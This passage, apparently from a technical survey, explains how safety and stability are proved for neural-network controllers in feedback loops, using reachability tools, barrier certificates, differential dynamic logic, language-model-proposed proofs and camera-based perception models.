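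Suppose the tank's controller is a network whose action lies between −0.5x − 0.05 and −0.5x + 0.05, where x is the current level. Adding x gives a next level between 0.5x − 0.05 and 0.5x + 0.05. The level is within ±0.55 after one period, and the range shrinks towards ±0.1. If the tool ignored the link between action and level, the same bounds would give ±1.55 after one period and keep growing. Everett and colleagues used this link and divided the starting set, and their bounds had a fifth of the excess of an earlier method's and took a 150th of the computing time.

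Star sets can preserve the link between states and actions exactly. *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control* (Tran, Cai et al., 2019) uses these sets, which resemble zonotopes but allow further linear constraints on the coefficients. If a neuron's input can be positive or negative, the method splits the set at zero. The neuron is linear in each half, so the result is exact. Each piece of the action set has the same coefficients as the states that produce it, so the method can combine each state with its own action.

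They tested the method on an emergency braking system whose controller came from reinforcement learning. Using star sets, they found the whole range of starting conditions for which the method could guarantee safety. An older method based on polyhedra, which lost the link, could not prove the system safe. But each cut can double the number of pieces, so twenty undecided neurons can produce up to about a million in a single control period. A version of the method that needs less computation therefore encloses all the pieces in one set after each step.

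### The car behind a braking car

The competition's adaptive-cruise benchmark shows how these methods work together. A neural network controls a car that follows another car, and the lead car starts to brake at about 2 metres per second squared. The starting ranges are as follows:

| | Lead car | Following car |
|---|---|---|
| Position (metres) | 90 to 110 | 10 to 11 |
| Speed (metres per second) | 32 to 32.2 | 30 to 30.2 |
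| Acceleration | 0 | 0 |

For the next five seconds, the gap must be at least 10 metres plus the distance the following car travels in 1.4 seconds. At the start, the required gap is about 52 metres, and the actual gap is between 79 and 100 metres.

The network has five layers of 20 neurons and outputs an acceleration every 0.1 seconds. Its inputs are the desired speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the gap and the difference in speed. For the first step, a tool has to bound the network's output for every gap from 79 to 100 metres and every speed difference from 1.8 to 2.2 metres per second. It then computes how both cars can move during the next 0.1 seconds, including the car's lag in following an acceleration command. Repeating this 50 times covers the five seconds.

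All four tools proved the requirement. Sasaki and colleagues report times of 0.12 seconds for immrax, 0.49 for JuliaReach, 2.9 for CROWN-Reach and 3.2 for CORA. The immrax analysis again treated the network as reacting continuously.

The requirement is quite easy to meet. By a rough calculation, if the following car held its speed, the gap would still be about 67 metres after five seconds in the worst case. To break the requirement, the network would have to command an acceleration of roughly 0.9 metres per second squared for the whole five seconds, so fairly loose bounds on its output are enough for a proof.

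### The other 2026 results

The difficulty of the competition's 12 benchmarks varies widely. The table gives the seconds each tool took to prove the requirement in some of them. A dash means that there is no reported result:

| Benchmark | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise | 6 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 | – |
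| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 4 | unknown | 67 | 825 | – |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 33 | 3,466 | unknown | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | unknown | – | unknown | – |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 412 | 135 | not proved | – |
| Navigation, trained on sets | 4 | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 | 33 |

The number of state variables is a poor guide to how hard a system is to verify. CORA verified the quadrotor, which has 12 variables, in half a minute. Spacecraft docking has only four, but neither tool that reported a result for it could settle it. JuliaReach did prove the docking requirement after the range of starting speeds was halved in both directions. This lowered the highest starting speed from just under the limit to about half of it, leaving much more room for approximation errors.

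No tool was best on every problem. CORA was about 100 times as fast as CROWN-Reach on the quadrotor but could not verify the double pendulum. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach both verified it after dividing the set of starting states into smaller sets.

Training the navigation network on whole sets of states helped every tool that was run on both versions. CROWN-Reach had to divide the starting set into 640 pieces for the standard network but only 25 for the set-trained one. This suggests that the training made the network easier to bound, and not only with CORA's method.

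The attitude-control benchmark, in which a network steers a rotating body, has a less clear result. Three tools proved that the system avoids the unsafe set. Sasaki and colleagues list immrax as having found a violation, but elsewhere in their report they say it verified the benchmark. They also name attitude control as a case where continuous feedback can change the outcome.

The tools have improved mostly in speed since 2025. They settled essentially the same cases as the year before, but JuliaReach cut its time for the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

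### Splitting only where it helps

Dividing the starting set makes every approximation tighter, but the number of pieces grows quickly. Halving each of 12 ranges gives 4,096 pieces, and cutting each into ten gives a trillion. Branch and bound splits only where necessary. The tool first tries to prove the requirement for the whole set. If the bounds are too loose and it finds no violation, it splits the problem in two and tries again on each half.

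*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) applies this to the network and the plant together, in a program called CLIPPER. The program represents all time steps as one computation and expresses later states in terms of the starting state, which preserves the links between steps. It can split the range of a state variable at the start or at any later step, or split a neuron's input at zero. It chooses the split that it estimates would improve the final bound most. With the same number of pieces, splitting at later steps as well as at the start made the final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller on two benchmarks.

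CLIPPER handled 10 of the 12 cases from the 2025 competition, while CORA handled eight and immrax seven. In six of the 10, CLIPPER proved that the system meets its requirement, and in the other four it computed reachable sets for systems that violate theirs. It failed on the other two cases, the quadrotor and spacecraft docking. It also took about six times as long as CORA on the unicycle and 3 to 14 times as long on the navigation tasks. Akinwande and colleagues attribute this to the wrapping effect, because CLIPPER stores each set as a box and these vehicles turn.

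These times are not comparable with the competition's, because they were measured on discrete-time versions of the plants that move in straight-line steps. This change can also alter the verification result. In the TORA benchmark, a cart on a spring must reach a target region within five seconds. All four competition tools proved this for two controllers, but Akinwande and colleagues list the requirement as false for both.

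The jumps are the likely cause. The cart swings back and forth with almost no damping, and each 0.5-second jump follows the direction of motion at its start, which enlarges the swing by about 12 percent. After ten jumps, the swing is three times too large, and the cart misses the target. A proof about a discrete-time version therefore establishes little about the real plant unless it also accounts for the error the jumps introduce.

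### Working backwards from the goal or the danger

Backward analysis works back from final states, as in Bak and Tran's search from near-collisions between aircraft. When disturbances affect the system, two kinds of backward set are useful. The "may" set contains every state from which some disturbance leads to the unsafe region, and the "must" set contains the states from which the system reaches its goal whatever the disturbance. A tool can safely overestimate the "may" set and underestimate the "must" set.

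*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) combines both directions, computing most of the steps forwards from the start and the last few backwards from the end. If the forward set lies inside the must set at the step where the two computations meet, the system reaches its goal. If it lies entirely outside the may set and no earlier forward set touches the unsafe region, the system stays safe.

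A neural network is hard to run backwards because many inputs can give the same output. FABRIC starts with a wide range of possible earlier states, rules out those that cannot lead to the target, and repeats the calculation with the smaller range. In the attitude-control benchmark, repeating the calculation made the may set about 200 times smaller. For the must set, FABRIC computes a candidate box from sampled states and then confirms it with forward analysis.

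Whether FABRIC is faster than forward analysis alone depends on the system. For the largest of three unicycle networks, one run of forward analysis alone took 2,928 seconds to check both that the unicycle reaches its goal and that it avoids the unsafe region. FABRIC took 794 seconds to prove both, 385 for the first property and 409 for the second, with 47 steps forwards and three backwards. FABRIC took about twice as long as forward analysis alone on attitude control, and about eight to nine times as long on the simple TORA system.

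### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability also works backwards, but it computes a number for every state instead of moving a set. This number is the smallest safety margin the system will have in the remaining time under the worst possible disturbances. If it is zero or negative, the disturbances can force a failure.

Let l(x) be the margin in state x, for example the distance to the nearest obstacle, and let V(x, t) be the worst margin from time t until the end, T. At the end, V(x, T) = l(x). For earlier times, a computer can work backwards in small steps of length Δ:

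V(x, t) = the smaller of l(x) and the lowest value of V(x + f(x, π(x), w)·Δ, t + Δ) over all disturbances w.

As Δ shrinks, this rule becomes a differential equation, which gives the method its name.

Suppose the water tank has continuous feedback with a gain of 0.5, a disturbance can change the level by up to 0.6 centimetres per second, and the level must stay within 1 centimetre of its target for two seconds. If the level starts 0.5 centimetres above the target, the worst disturbance raises it to 0.94, so V is 0.06 and the state is safe. If it starts at 0.8, it reaches 1.05, so V is −0.05 and the state is unsafe. The boundary between safe and unsafe starting levels above the target is about 0.66 centimetres.

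Hamilton-Jacobi reachability handles nonlinear plants and oddly shaped unsafe regions without fitting the reachable states into a zonotope or another fixed shape. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, extend it to fixed neural controllers. When the network is too complex for an exact calculation, they bound its possible outputs in each state and assume the worst action within those bounds. Bounding each state separately preserves much of the link between state and action. The result can be too pessimistic, but the bounds do not make an unsafe state look safe.

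The main obstacle is the cost. Computers usually solve the equation on a grid that covers all combinations of the state variables. With 100 grid points per variable, the number of values grows as follows:

| State variables | Grid values |
|---|---|
| 2 | 10 thousand |
| 4 | 100 million |
| 6 | 1 trillion |
| 12 | 1 trillion × 1 trillion |

Six variables need 4 terabytes for a single moment, at four bytes per value. A coarser grid saves memory but increases the numerical error, which a strict proof would have to account for. The method is therefore most practical for systems with few state variables. For the quadrotor's 12 variables, even ten grid points per variable would require a trillion values.

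## Can safety be proved for all time?

Each reachability proof from the 2026 competition covers a fixed period. The cruise-control proof, for example, covers five seconds and doesn't rule out a crash after that. The water tank in the Hamilton–Jacobi example has a gain of 0.5 and a disturbance of up to 0.6 centimetres per second. If the level starts 0.5 centimetres above its target, it stays within the 1-centimetre limit for the required two seconds, but a disturbance that keeps pushing upwards takes it past the limit after about 2.5 seconds.

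We can prove safety for all time by finding an invariant, a set of states that the closed loop never leaves once inside. If the set contains every permitted starting state and no unsafe state, the system is always safe. We can check an invariant without following any trajectory, by showing that the system can't cross the edge of the set on its way out. For the tank, the levels from −1.3 to 1.3 centimetres form an invariant. At 1.3, the feedback lowers the level at 0.65 centimetres per second, which is more than the disturbance can add. The level therefore always stays within a limit of 1.5 centimetres, although it can exceed a limit of 1.

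Reachability tools sometimes find an invariant as a by-product. If the computed set at one sampling instant lies inside the set from an earlier one, all later behavior stays within what the tool has already checked. In the tank with the network controller, for example, levels within ±1 lead to levels within ±0.55 one period later. In a cruise-control case, however, Teuber and colleagues found that approximation errors kept the leading closed-loop tools from giving a guarantee without a time limit.

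### Barrier certificates and Lyapunov functions

With several state variables, it is convenient to describe an invariant by a function that is positive inside the set and negative outside. A function that proves safety in this way is a barrier certificate. Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Cert*, use these conditions for a barrier certificate B:

1. B is at least 0 in every starting state.
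2. B is below 0 in every unsafe state.
3. Wherever B equals 0, the system's motion makes B increase.

To reach an unsafe state, a trajectory would have to take B from positive to negative, which is impossible because B is rising whenever it equals 0. Suppose the tank starts within ±1 and must stay within ±1.5. Then B(x) = 1.69 − x² works. It is at least 0.69 at the start and negative beyond ±1.3. If x′ = −0.5x + w, where the disturbance w stays within ±0.6, B changes at the rate x² − 2xw. At x = ±1.3, where B equals 0, this rate is at least 1.69 − 1.56 = 0.13.

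A Lyapunov function proves stability instead. It is a function V that is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and never increases as the system moves. If V also decreases everywhere except at the target, trajectories that start close enough converge to the target.

Consider a weight on a spring with friction, with position x and speed v, that follows the equations x′ = v and v′ = −x − v. An obvious choice is V = x² + v², which is proportional to the energy. It changes at the rate −2v², so it never increases, and a small push leads only to small movements. But the rate is zero whenever the weight is momentarily still, even far from its target, so this V does not meet the stricter condition. The function V = 3x² + 2xv + 2v² meets it, because it changes at the rate −2x² − 2v². We can prove more about the same system with the second function, but it is harder to guess.

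A Lyapunov function V also provides invariants. V can't increase along a trajectory, so a trajectory that starts in the region where V is below some value c stays there, as long as the Lyapunov conditions hold throughout the region.

### A braking rule for any length of trip

A car approaches a stationary obstacle at speed v. It can brake at rate b and accelerate at rate A, and its controller makes a new decision at least once every ε seconds. When can the car safely accelerate?

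The car needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, so the distance d to the obstacle has to satisfy

d ≥ v²/(2b).

This condition is an invariant while the car brakes. The distance shrinks at the rate v, and so does the stopping distance, because the derivative of v²/(2b) is −v when v′ = −b. Accelerating is more dangerous because the car may not be able to change its mind for ε seconds. In that time, it travels εv + Aε²/2 metres and reaches a speed of v + Aε, from which it needs another (v + Aε)²/(2b) metres to stop. Adding the two distances gives

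d ≥ v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv).

If the car accelerates only when it has the required distance to the obstacle, and otherwise brakes, it never hits the obstacle, however long the trip lasts. For speed v = 20 m/s, braking b = 5 m/s² and acceleration A = 2 m/s², the required distance is about 42.8 metres with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and 54.4 metres with 0.5 seconds.

A controller that ignored the reaction time might accelerate whenever d is at least v²/(2b), which is 40 metres here. If it starts accelerating at exactly 40 metres and can't react for half a second, the vehicle is then going 21 m/s with 29.75 metres left. Even under full braking, the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 12 m/s.

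The rule also covers jitter. The required distance grows with ε, so a distance that is sufficient for the longest reaction time is sufficient for every shorter one, in whatever order they occur. The water tank in the section on timing lacked this property, since a shorter delay could make it unstable.

### Differential dynamic logic and KeYmaera X

Derivations like this get long for realistic systems, and it is easy to miss a case. Differential dynamic logic, or dL, is a formal language in which a computer can check them. André Platzer developed it for systems that combine programs with differential equations. The braking car looks like this in dL:

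((a := −b ∪ (?rule; a := A)); t := 0; {d′ = −v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ ε})*

The sign ":=" assigns a value, "∪" means that either option may happen, and "?rule" lets the program continue only if the distance rule holds. The part in curly brackets lets the car move for any time up to ε seconds, as long as it doesn't roll backwards. The star repeats everything any number of times.

The safety claim is then

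d ≥ v²/(2b) ∧ v ≥ 0 → [car] d ≥ 0,

where "car" stands for the program above, b, A and ε are positive, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". A run can stop at any moment, so the claim covers every moment of the trip. The proof uses the invariant in three steps: the starting conditions imply it, it implies d ≥ 0, and one pass through the loop preserves it. For differential equations that nobody can solve exactly, dL has rules that work with derivatives, as in the braking argument above.

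KeYmaera X is an interactive theorem prover for dL. A person usually supplies the invariant and the main steps, and the prover checks that every step follows from the rules of the logic. The result holds for all permitted values of v, b, A and ε, whereas a reachability tool works with given numerical ranges. The proof also applies to any controller that obeys the rule, because the program above specifies only when the car may accelerate, not when it should. Researchers call such a set of permitted actions a control envelope.

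Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues used differential dynamic logic (dL) to prove a rule for when a climb or descent advisory from ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system, is safe. Teuber and colleagues report that this work also showed the original ACAS X proposal was unsafe.

A rough calculation for one simple case shows what such a rule has to account for. Two aircraft fly level at the same altitude and will meet in six seconds. One receives an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second, and its pilot accelerates upwards at a quarter of g. The aircraft reaches that climb rate after 3.1 seconds and is 111 feet higher after six seconds, just over the required 100 feet. If the same advisory came a second later, the aircraft would gain only 86 feet.

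### How a neural network inherits a proof

KeYmaera X can't reason efficiently about thousands of network weights. In the method that Teuber and colleagues used for VerticalCAS, dL therefore handles only the physics, and a network verifier checks the resulting output property. For the braking car, the verifier would have to prove that

for every d and v with d ≥ v²/(2b), the network chooses "accelerate" only if the distance rule holds.

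The dL proof then applies to the network too, because the network takes only actions that the dL program allows. Its behavior in states outside the invariant doesn't affect safety, because the car never reaches them. A tool called ModelPlex derives the condition on the controller's actions from the dL model.

The condition contains v², but most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues' program therefore replaces curves with straight-line bounds, runs a linear verifier, and checks each apparent violation against the original formula. Without this check, one of the two VerticalCAS networks that passed, which decides what to do after a "do not climb" advisory, would have failed. Teuber and colleagues also had to limit the number of separate queries. A simple way of splitting up the VerticalCAS rule could have produced up to 39 trillion queries, while their method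 produced about 19,000.

The two safe VerticalCAS networks took 17 and 21 minutes to verify. The program found a first violation in each of the six unsafe networks after 2 to 83 minutes, and took 3.7 to 5.5 hours in total per network to list every unsafe region. Engineers can use this list to retrain the network or decide where a backup controller should take over. When the researchers allowed the intruder to climb or descend, they found violations even for the two networks that had passed.

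The method was also tried on two other systems. Checking the cruise-control networks took between 47 and 300 seconds. A network that steered a Zeppelin in changing wind performed very well in simulation, but the verifier showed that it was unsafe in large parts of its input space because the network couldn't cope with certain unlikely gusts. The largest network verified had 270 neurons.

### Crashes that 1,000 simulations missed

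*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) extends the braking rule to a car that follows another on a single lane. The lead car can brake or accelerate at any moment, and the following car's reaction time and braking force can vary within limits. In the worst case, the lead car brakes as hard as possible while the following car's brakes are at their weakest.

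Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s, the lead car can brake at up to 8 m/s², and the following car is only guaranteed to brake at 5 m/s². The lead car could stop in as little as 25 metres, while the following car needs 40, so the gap must be more than 15 metres. To accelerate safely at 2 m/s² with a reaction time of half a second, the following car needs a gap of more than about 29.4 metres. KeYmaera X checked the main proof for the following car in about 15 seconds.

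The team then trained a neural network to choose between braking, holding speed and accelerating, and checked it against the rule. After 3.6 hours, the verifier had found 14,917 regions in which the network made an unsafe choice. Simulations based on these regions produced 538 crashes in the simulator's normal traffic, all of which the car could have avoided by braking. With a lead car that braked hard, they produced 3,593. Prebet and colleagues think the network hadn't learned to brake in time because cars in the simulator's normal traffic seldom brake hard.

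A second network was trained with other cars that had a 15 percent chance of starting an emergency stop at each step. It had no crashes in 1,000 random simulations with a braking lead car. The verifier still found 11,059 unsafe regions, and simulations based on them led to 8,713 crashes with a braking lead car. These counts don't measure how often the car would crash on the road, because those simulations were deliberately started in situations the network handled badly. But they show that a network can complete 1,000 random runs without a crash and still make many dangerous decisions.

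In 221 of the simulated situations, the car crashed even when it made an emergency stop, which is safe according to the proof. The simulator's coarse time steps caused these crashes, which disappeared when the researchers made the steps smaller.

### Rounding errors

The proofs above treat all numbers as exact, but computers round them. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) shows that rounding can make a rule unsafe even when it is provably safe in exact arithmetic.

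In one example, a robot at distance p from a wall picks a new speed v every T seconds. It can only move forwards, and it may choose any speed for which p − Tv is at least 0. With exact numbers, it never hits the wall. But once it is touching the wall, the only permitted speed is 0, and an error that turns 0 into 0.001 causes a collision. Stopping earlier doesn't prevent this, because the robot can't reverse and repeated small errors can still push it into the wall. The repaired rule lets the robot move backwards and requires that p − T(v + δ) be at least 0, where δ is the largest possible error.

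The braking rule has a similar weakness. A car travelling at 20 m/s, 40 metres from an obstacle, has to brake at exactly 5 m/s². At 4.9 m/s², it needs 40.8 metres to stop. The three researchers found that the cruise-control rule from the 2024 paper had this kind of flaw because it relied on exact full braking. They had to revise the rule before they could verify a network against it.

They describe the problem as a game. The controller chooses an action that the rule permits, and an opponent then changes it by up to δ. The opponent stands for rounding errors, but can also stand for errors in sensors and actuators. A rule is robust if the controller always has a choice that stays safe whatever the opponent does. After proving a network safe for a given δ, they use another program to generate code whose rounding errors stay within δ.

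| Network | Proof, exact numbers | Proof, with errors | Generating the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, any acceleration | 2 minutes | 9 minutes | 1.5 hours |
| Cruise control, three actions | 59 seconds | 1 minute | 2 hours |
| VerticalCAS, after "do not climb" | 19 minutes | 27 minutes | 1.7 hours |
| VerticalCAS, after "do not descend" | 16 minutes | 19 minutes | 1.8 hours |

Knowing how much error is harmless can also make a controller faster. The simple robot stayed safe with errors of up to 0.25, so its controller needed at most 17 bits per number instead of 32, and its computing time fell from 68 to 30 clock cycles. The four networks in the table saved only about 2 to 6 percent of the bits and ran almost no faster.

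### Networks trained to be certificates

A network can inherit a proof only if someone has already found one. For many plants nobody has, so researchers train a second neural network to serve as the barrier certificate or Lyapunov function. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes the usual cycle:

1. A learner trains the network to meet the conditions at a sample of states.
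2. A verifier searches the whole region for a state in which a condition fails.
3. If it finds one, the learner adds this counterexample to its sample and trains again.
4. If it proves that there are none, the network is a valid certificate.

The learner can be imprecise, because only the verifier's proof establishes safety. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) calls the combination unintuitive but says it works surprisingly well on many kinds of problem. However, the cycle is not guaranteed to finish, because the verifier may keep finding counterexamples or run out of time.

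Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, train the controller and the Lyapunov function together. Because this often fails when both start from random weights, they first train the controller to copy a standard linear design, then train a Lyapunov function for that controller. After that, they use counterexamples to improve both together.

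They also choose a type of network that always gives different outputs for different inputs, which makes part of the proof unnecessary. V(x) is half the squared distance between the network's outputs at x and at the target, so V is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, whatever the weights are. The verifier only has to prove that V decreases from one time step to the next.

Even when a check of this kind succeeds, the guarantee covers only starting states where V is lower than anywhere just outside the checked region, because a trajectory from elsewhere could jump out of the region in a single step. Near the target, the decrease in V becomes too small to verify reliably, so Ledesma Martin and Pauli leave out a small area there. Their proof can therefore show that the system gets close to its target, but not that it settles on it.

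Verifiers for learned certificates have improved quickly. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers* (2025) adapted a fast neural network verifier to continuous-time systems. It reports checks 40 to 10,000 times faster than with dReal, an older general-purpose solver, and proven regions with 5 to 150,000 times the volume of those from earlier methods. For barrier certificates built from ReLU neurons, *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) gives a condition that holds exactly when the certificate is valid, so its algorithm can both confirm valid certificates and refute invalid ones.

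### Certificates and proofs from language models

A certificate can also be an ordinary formula, which is easier to check and understand than a neural network. Language models have become good at suggesting such formulas, and *BarrierBench* (2025) introduced 100 systems for testing this ability.

Cao and colleagues have a language model propose a formula and, where needed, a controller. SMT solvers then try either to find values that violate each condition or to prove that none exist. If they can do neither, a language model writes a proof for Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step. Failed attempts go back to the model that proposes the formulas.

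In one example, a system with two variables starts within 0.6 of the origin and must avoid a disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). The model proposed a controller and the barrier certificate B = 1 − x₁² − x₂², which is zero on the circle of radius 1 around the origin. SMT solvers proved three of the four conditions within their 30-second limit. The fourth condition, that B increases everywhere on the circle, contains a cosine, and the only solver that could handle it ran out of time. The third attempt at a Lean proof succeeded, showing that B increases there at a rate of at least 0.3.

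The full method verified 81 of 105 systems, compared with 63 when the language model had only one attempt. Cao and colleagues also ran five existing tools, most of which train neural networks, on the 51 systems that at least one of them supports. These tools verified 19 by their own standards, but only 11 of those certificates passed when Cao and colleagues allowed no numerical tolerance and no gap around the target. The language model method verified 40 of the 51 under the strict rules, but the existing tools solved two that it couldn't.

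*SLyM* (Fu, Li and You, 2026) uses a small language model only to choose the terms of a Lyapunov function, such as x₁² or x₂²·exp(x₁), and calculates the coefficients by ordinary optimisation. This method found acceptable functions for 92 of 109 systems from the control literature, while SOSTOOLS, a standard program that searches among polynomials, found them for 68. The acceptance test combines formal checks with numerical sampling, so we shouldn't count all 92 as proofs.

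Language models can also write complete dL proofs. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 five problems that KeYmaera X's own automation could not solve. GPT-5 proposed a proof, KeYmaera X reported where it failed, and GPT-5 summarized the lessons and tried again. GPT-5 proved all five, with a budget of $24 each. One problem, about the cooling system of a nuclear power plant, had taken a human expert three days, and GPT-5 proved it in less than an hour for about $7.

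In another problem, a forest department must keep a predator and its prey above given minimum populations forever. It can add animals of either species, but only at unpredictable times. The populations follow nonlinear equations that nobody can compute exactly over an unlimited period, and a reachability competition in 2025 covered only 3.64 time units of a similar system. GPT-5's proof avoids this computation by using the equations' balance point, at which neither population changes. The department can add just enough animals to reach that point and then wait as long as necessary. The invariant is that both populations are above their minimums and no higher than their balance levels.

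Such a proof is no less valid if a language model wrote it, because KeYmaera X or Lean checks the steps. A bad guess by the model only wastes time.

### Why finding an invariant can be hard

There is no general method for finding invariants, and a safe or stable system may not have one of the form that a tool searches for. Many tools search for polynomials because they are easy to handle. *On the Difficulty of Deciding Asymptotic Stability of Cubic Homogeneous Vector Fields* (2011) conjectured that a polynomial Lyapunov function always exists for stable systems whose equations are polynomials with all terms of the same degree. It also proved that this function may need an arbitrarily high degree, even for cubic equations in two variables.

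Liu and Fitzsimmons (2026), in *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field*, disproved the conjecture, with a proof that Lean has checked. Their counterexample is quite small:

x′ = 4x³ − x²y − 6xy² − y³
y′ = x³ + 4x²y + xy² − 6y³

The state circles the origin, moving away from it in some directions and towards it in others, but gets closer overall. No polynomial is a Lyapunov function for this system, but (x² + y²)·exp(−10xy/(x² + y²)) is. A tool that only tries polynomials would therefore never find a proof, although a short one exists. Even for cubic systems of this class, deciding stability is strongly NP-hard, so probably no method is fast for all of them.

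### What the proof leaves out

Even a proof that covers all time applies only to the model. Prebet and colleagues noticed that the standard version of their driving simulator didn't match its own written specification. Its "brake" action lowers the target speed by one step instead of applying the brakes, so a car at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would respond to "brake" by accelerating to 15 m/s. The dL proof assumes that braking slows the car, so they had to change the simulator's settings and train new networks before the proof could apply.

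The guarantee also covers only the stated requirement, so the braking rule doesn't ensure that the car ever arrives. The model used by Prebet and colleagues contains only one other car, which is either ahead or behind. The safe response is to brake if that car is too close ahead and to accelerate if it is too close behind, but the proof doesn't cover a car with one car ahead and another behind.

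## Can a controller that sees through a camera be verified?

The braking rule needs two numbers, the distance to the obstacle and the car's speed. Many newer controllers have to estimate them from camera images, which adds a step to the loop that no equation describes. We can calculate how the distance changes when a car brakes, but not what picture its camera will take 20 metres from the obstacle. The picture also depends on the light, the weather, the paint of the car ahead and whatever is beside the road.

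Without such an equation, it is hard to state what a proof should cover. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) gives the example of requiring a network to recognise every image of a car 5 metres ahead. A verifier needs an exact description of that set of images, and nobody can write one. We could instead take a known image and allow a small change to every pixel. That set can be described exactly, but it leaves out changes that matter in practice, such as a low sun or skid marks.

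In some simple settings, geometry can supply the missing equation. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) builds a mapping from states to images for which existing tools can compute bounds. Cai and colleagues note that geometric camera models do not work for complex scenes. For such scenes, researchers have replaced the camera with a limit on the perception error, a table of error rates, or a second neural network that generates images.

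### A limit on the perception error

A perception contract specifies how wrong the vision system may be in each state without endangering the vehicle. The term comes from Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, who learn such contracts from a finite set of images. Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, had already computed similar limits for a car that has to stay in its lane. The car uses LaneNet, a network that finds lane markings in images of 512 by 256 pixels. From these markings, the vision system estimates the car's distance from the lane centre and its angle to the lane. The method works like this:

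1. Divide the possible states into cells, for example 0.3 metres by 3 degrees.
2. In each cell, compare the estimates with the true values on simulated images, and fit a linear formula for the typical estimate.
3. Compute the smallest deviation from the typical estimate that could make the car's tracking error grow at the next step. The contract allows only smaller deviations.
4. Measure what share of the real estimates meet the contract.

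The first three steps prove that the car stays in its lane if every estimate meets the contract. The fourth step measures statistically how often the estimates do. In some cells, more than 90 percent of them met the contract, on roads with two, four or six lanes, by day and at dawn. With 300 images per cell, the true share could be about 6 percentage points lower than the measured one, at 90 percent confidence.

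The proof holds only if every estimate satisfies the contract, so a cell where 95 percent of them do is not proven safe. Hsieh and colleagues also warn against treating this percentage as a probability of safety, because the test images may not occur in the same proportions on the road. They consider a formal link between the contract and the actual vision system well beyond available techniques.

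The contract works worst near the lane centre, where the car is safest. A perfectly centred car has no tracking error, so any mistake by the vision system makes the error grow and breaks the contract. A small drift there is harmless, so the low scores reflect the strict requirement more than the quality of the vision system.

The main advantage of contracts is that nobody has to analyse the vision network itself. Hsieh and colleagues needed less than ten seconds per cell on average, even though LaneNet is far larger than the networks that verifiers usually handle. Engineers can also use the result to see how accurate the vision system has to be in each part of the lane.

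### Error rates from test images

A contract limits the errors but ignores how often each one occurs. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, build a probabilistic model from these frequencies. They studied an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. Its network, TaxiNet, estimates the aircraft's position and heading from a camera image. They ran it on 11,108 images with known answers and sorted the results into classes. These are the results for the heading:

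| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

These shares, and similar ones for the position, go into a Markov chain, a model that moves between a finite number of states with fixed probabilities. The aircraft is in one of five position classes and one of three heading classes. At each step, the chain draws an estimate at random, and the controller's rules and a simple model of the aircraft determine the next state. The program PRISM then computes the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns more than 35 degrees away from it.

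We can calculate the risk over the first two decisions by hand. The aircraft starts on the centre line, heading straight. With probability 0.27, wrong estimates make the controller turn right, which leaves the aircraft right of the line and heading right. From there, the controller turns right again with probability 0.037, which breaks the heading limit. The risk after two decisions is therefore about 1 percent. Wrong turns to the left add almost nothing, because TaxiNet nearly always recognises a left heading. The real risk may be quite different, because in this coarse model a single wrong turn moves the aircraft into a new heading class.

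The method assumes that the test images are representative and that conditions don't change later. The chain also treats each error as independent of the previous one. Suppose an error occurs in 10 percent of images. If the errors are independent, the probability of five in a row is 1 in 100,000. If a low sun causes the error and stays in view, the probability could be close to 1 in 10.

Later work addresses changing conditions. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) builds a separate error model for each environment condition and combines the analyses. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) adds a step that checks the guarantee against data from the setting where the system will operate.

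The error rates are also only estimates. Păsăreanu and colleagues computed confidence intervals to allow for this, but could not compute more than four steps within two hours. Without the intervals, PRISM computed 30 steps in less than a tenth of a second.

### Generating the images

A perception surrogate is a model that generates the images a camera could take in a given state. It replaces only the camera and keeps the real vision network in the loop. Katz, Corso and colleagues introduced this approach in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), for an aircraft taxiing down a runway at 5 metres per second with a camera on its wing.

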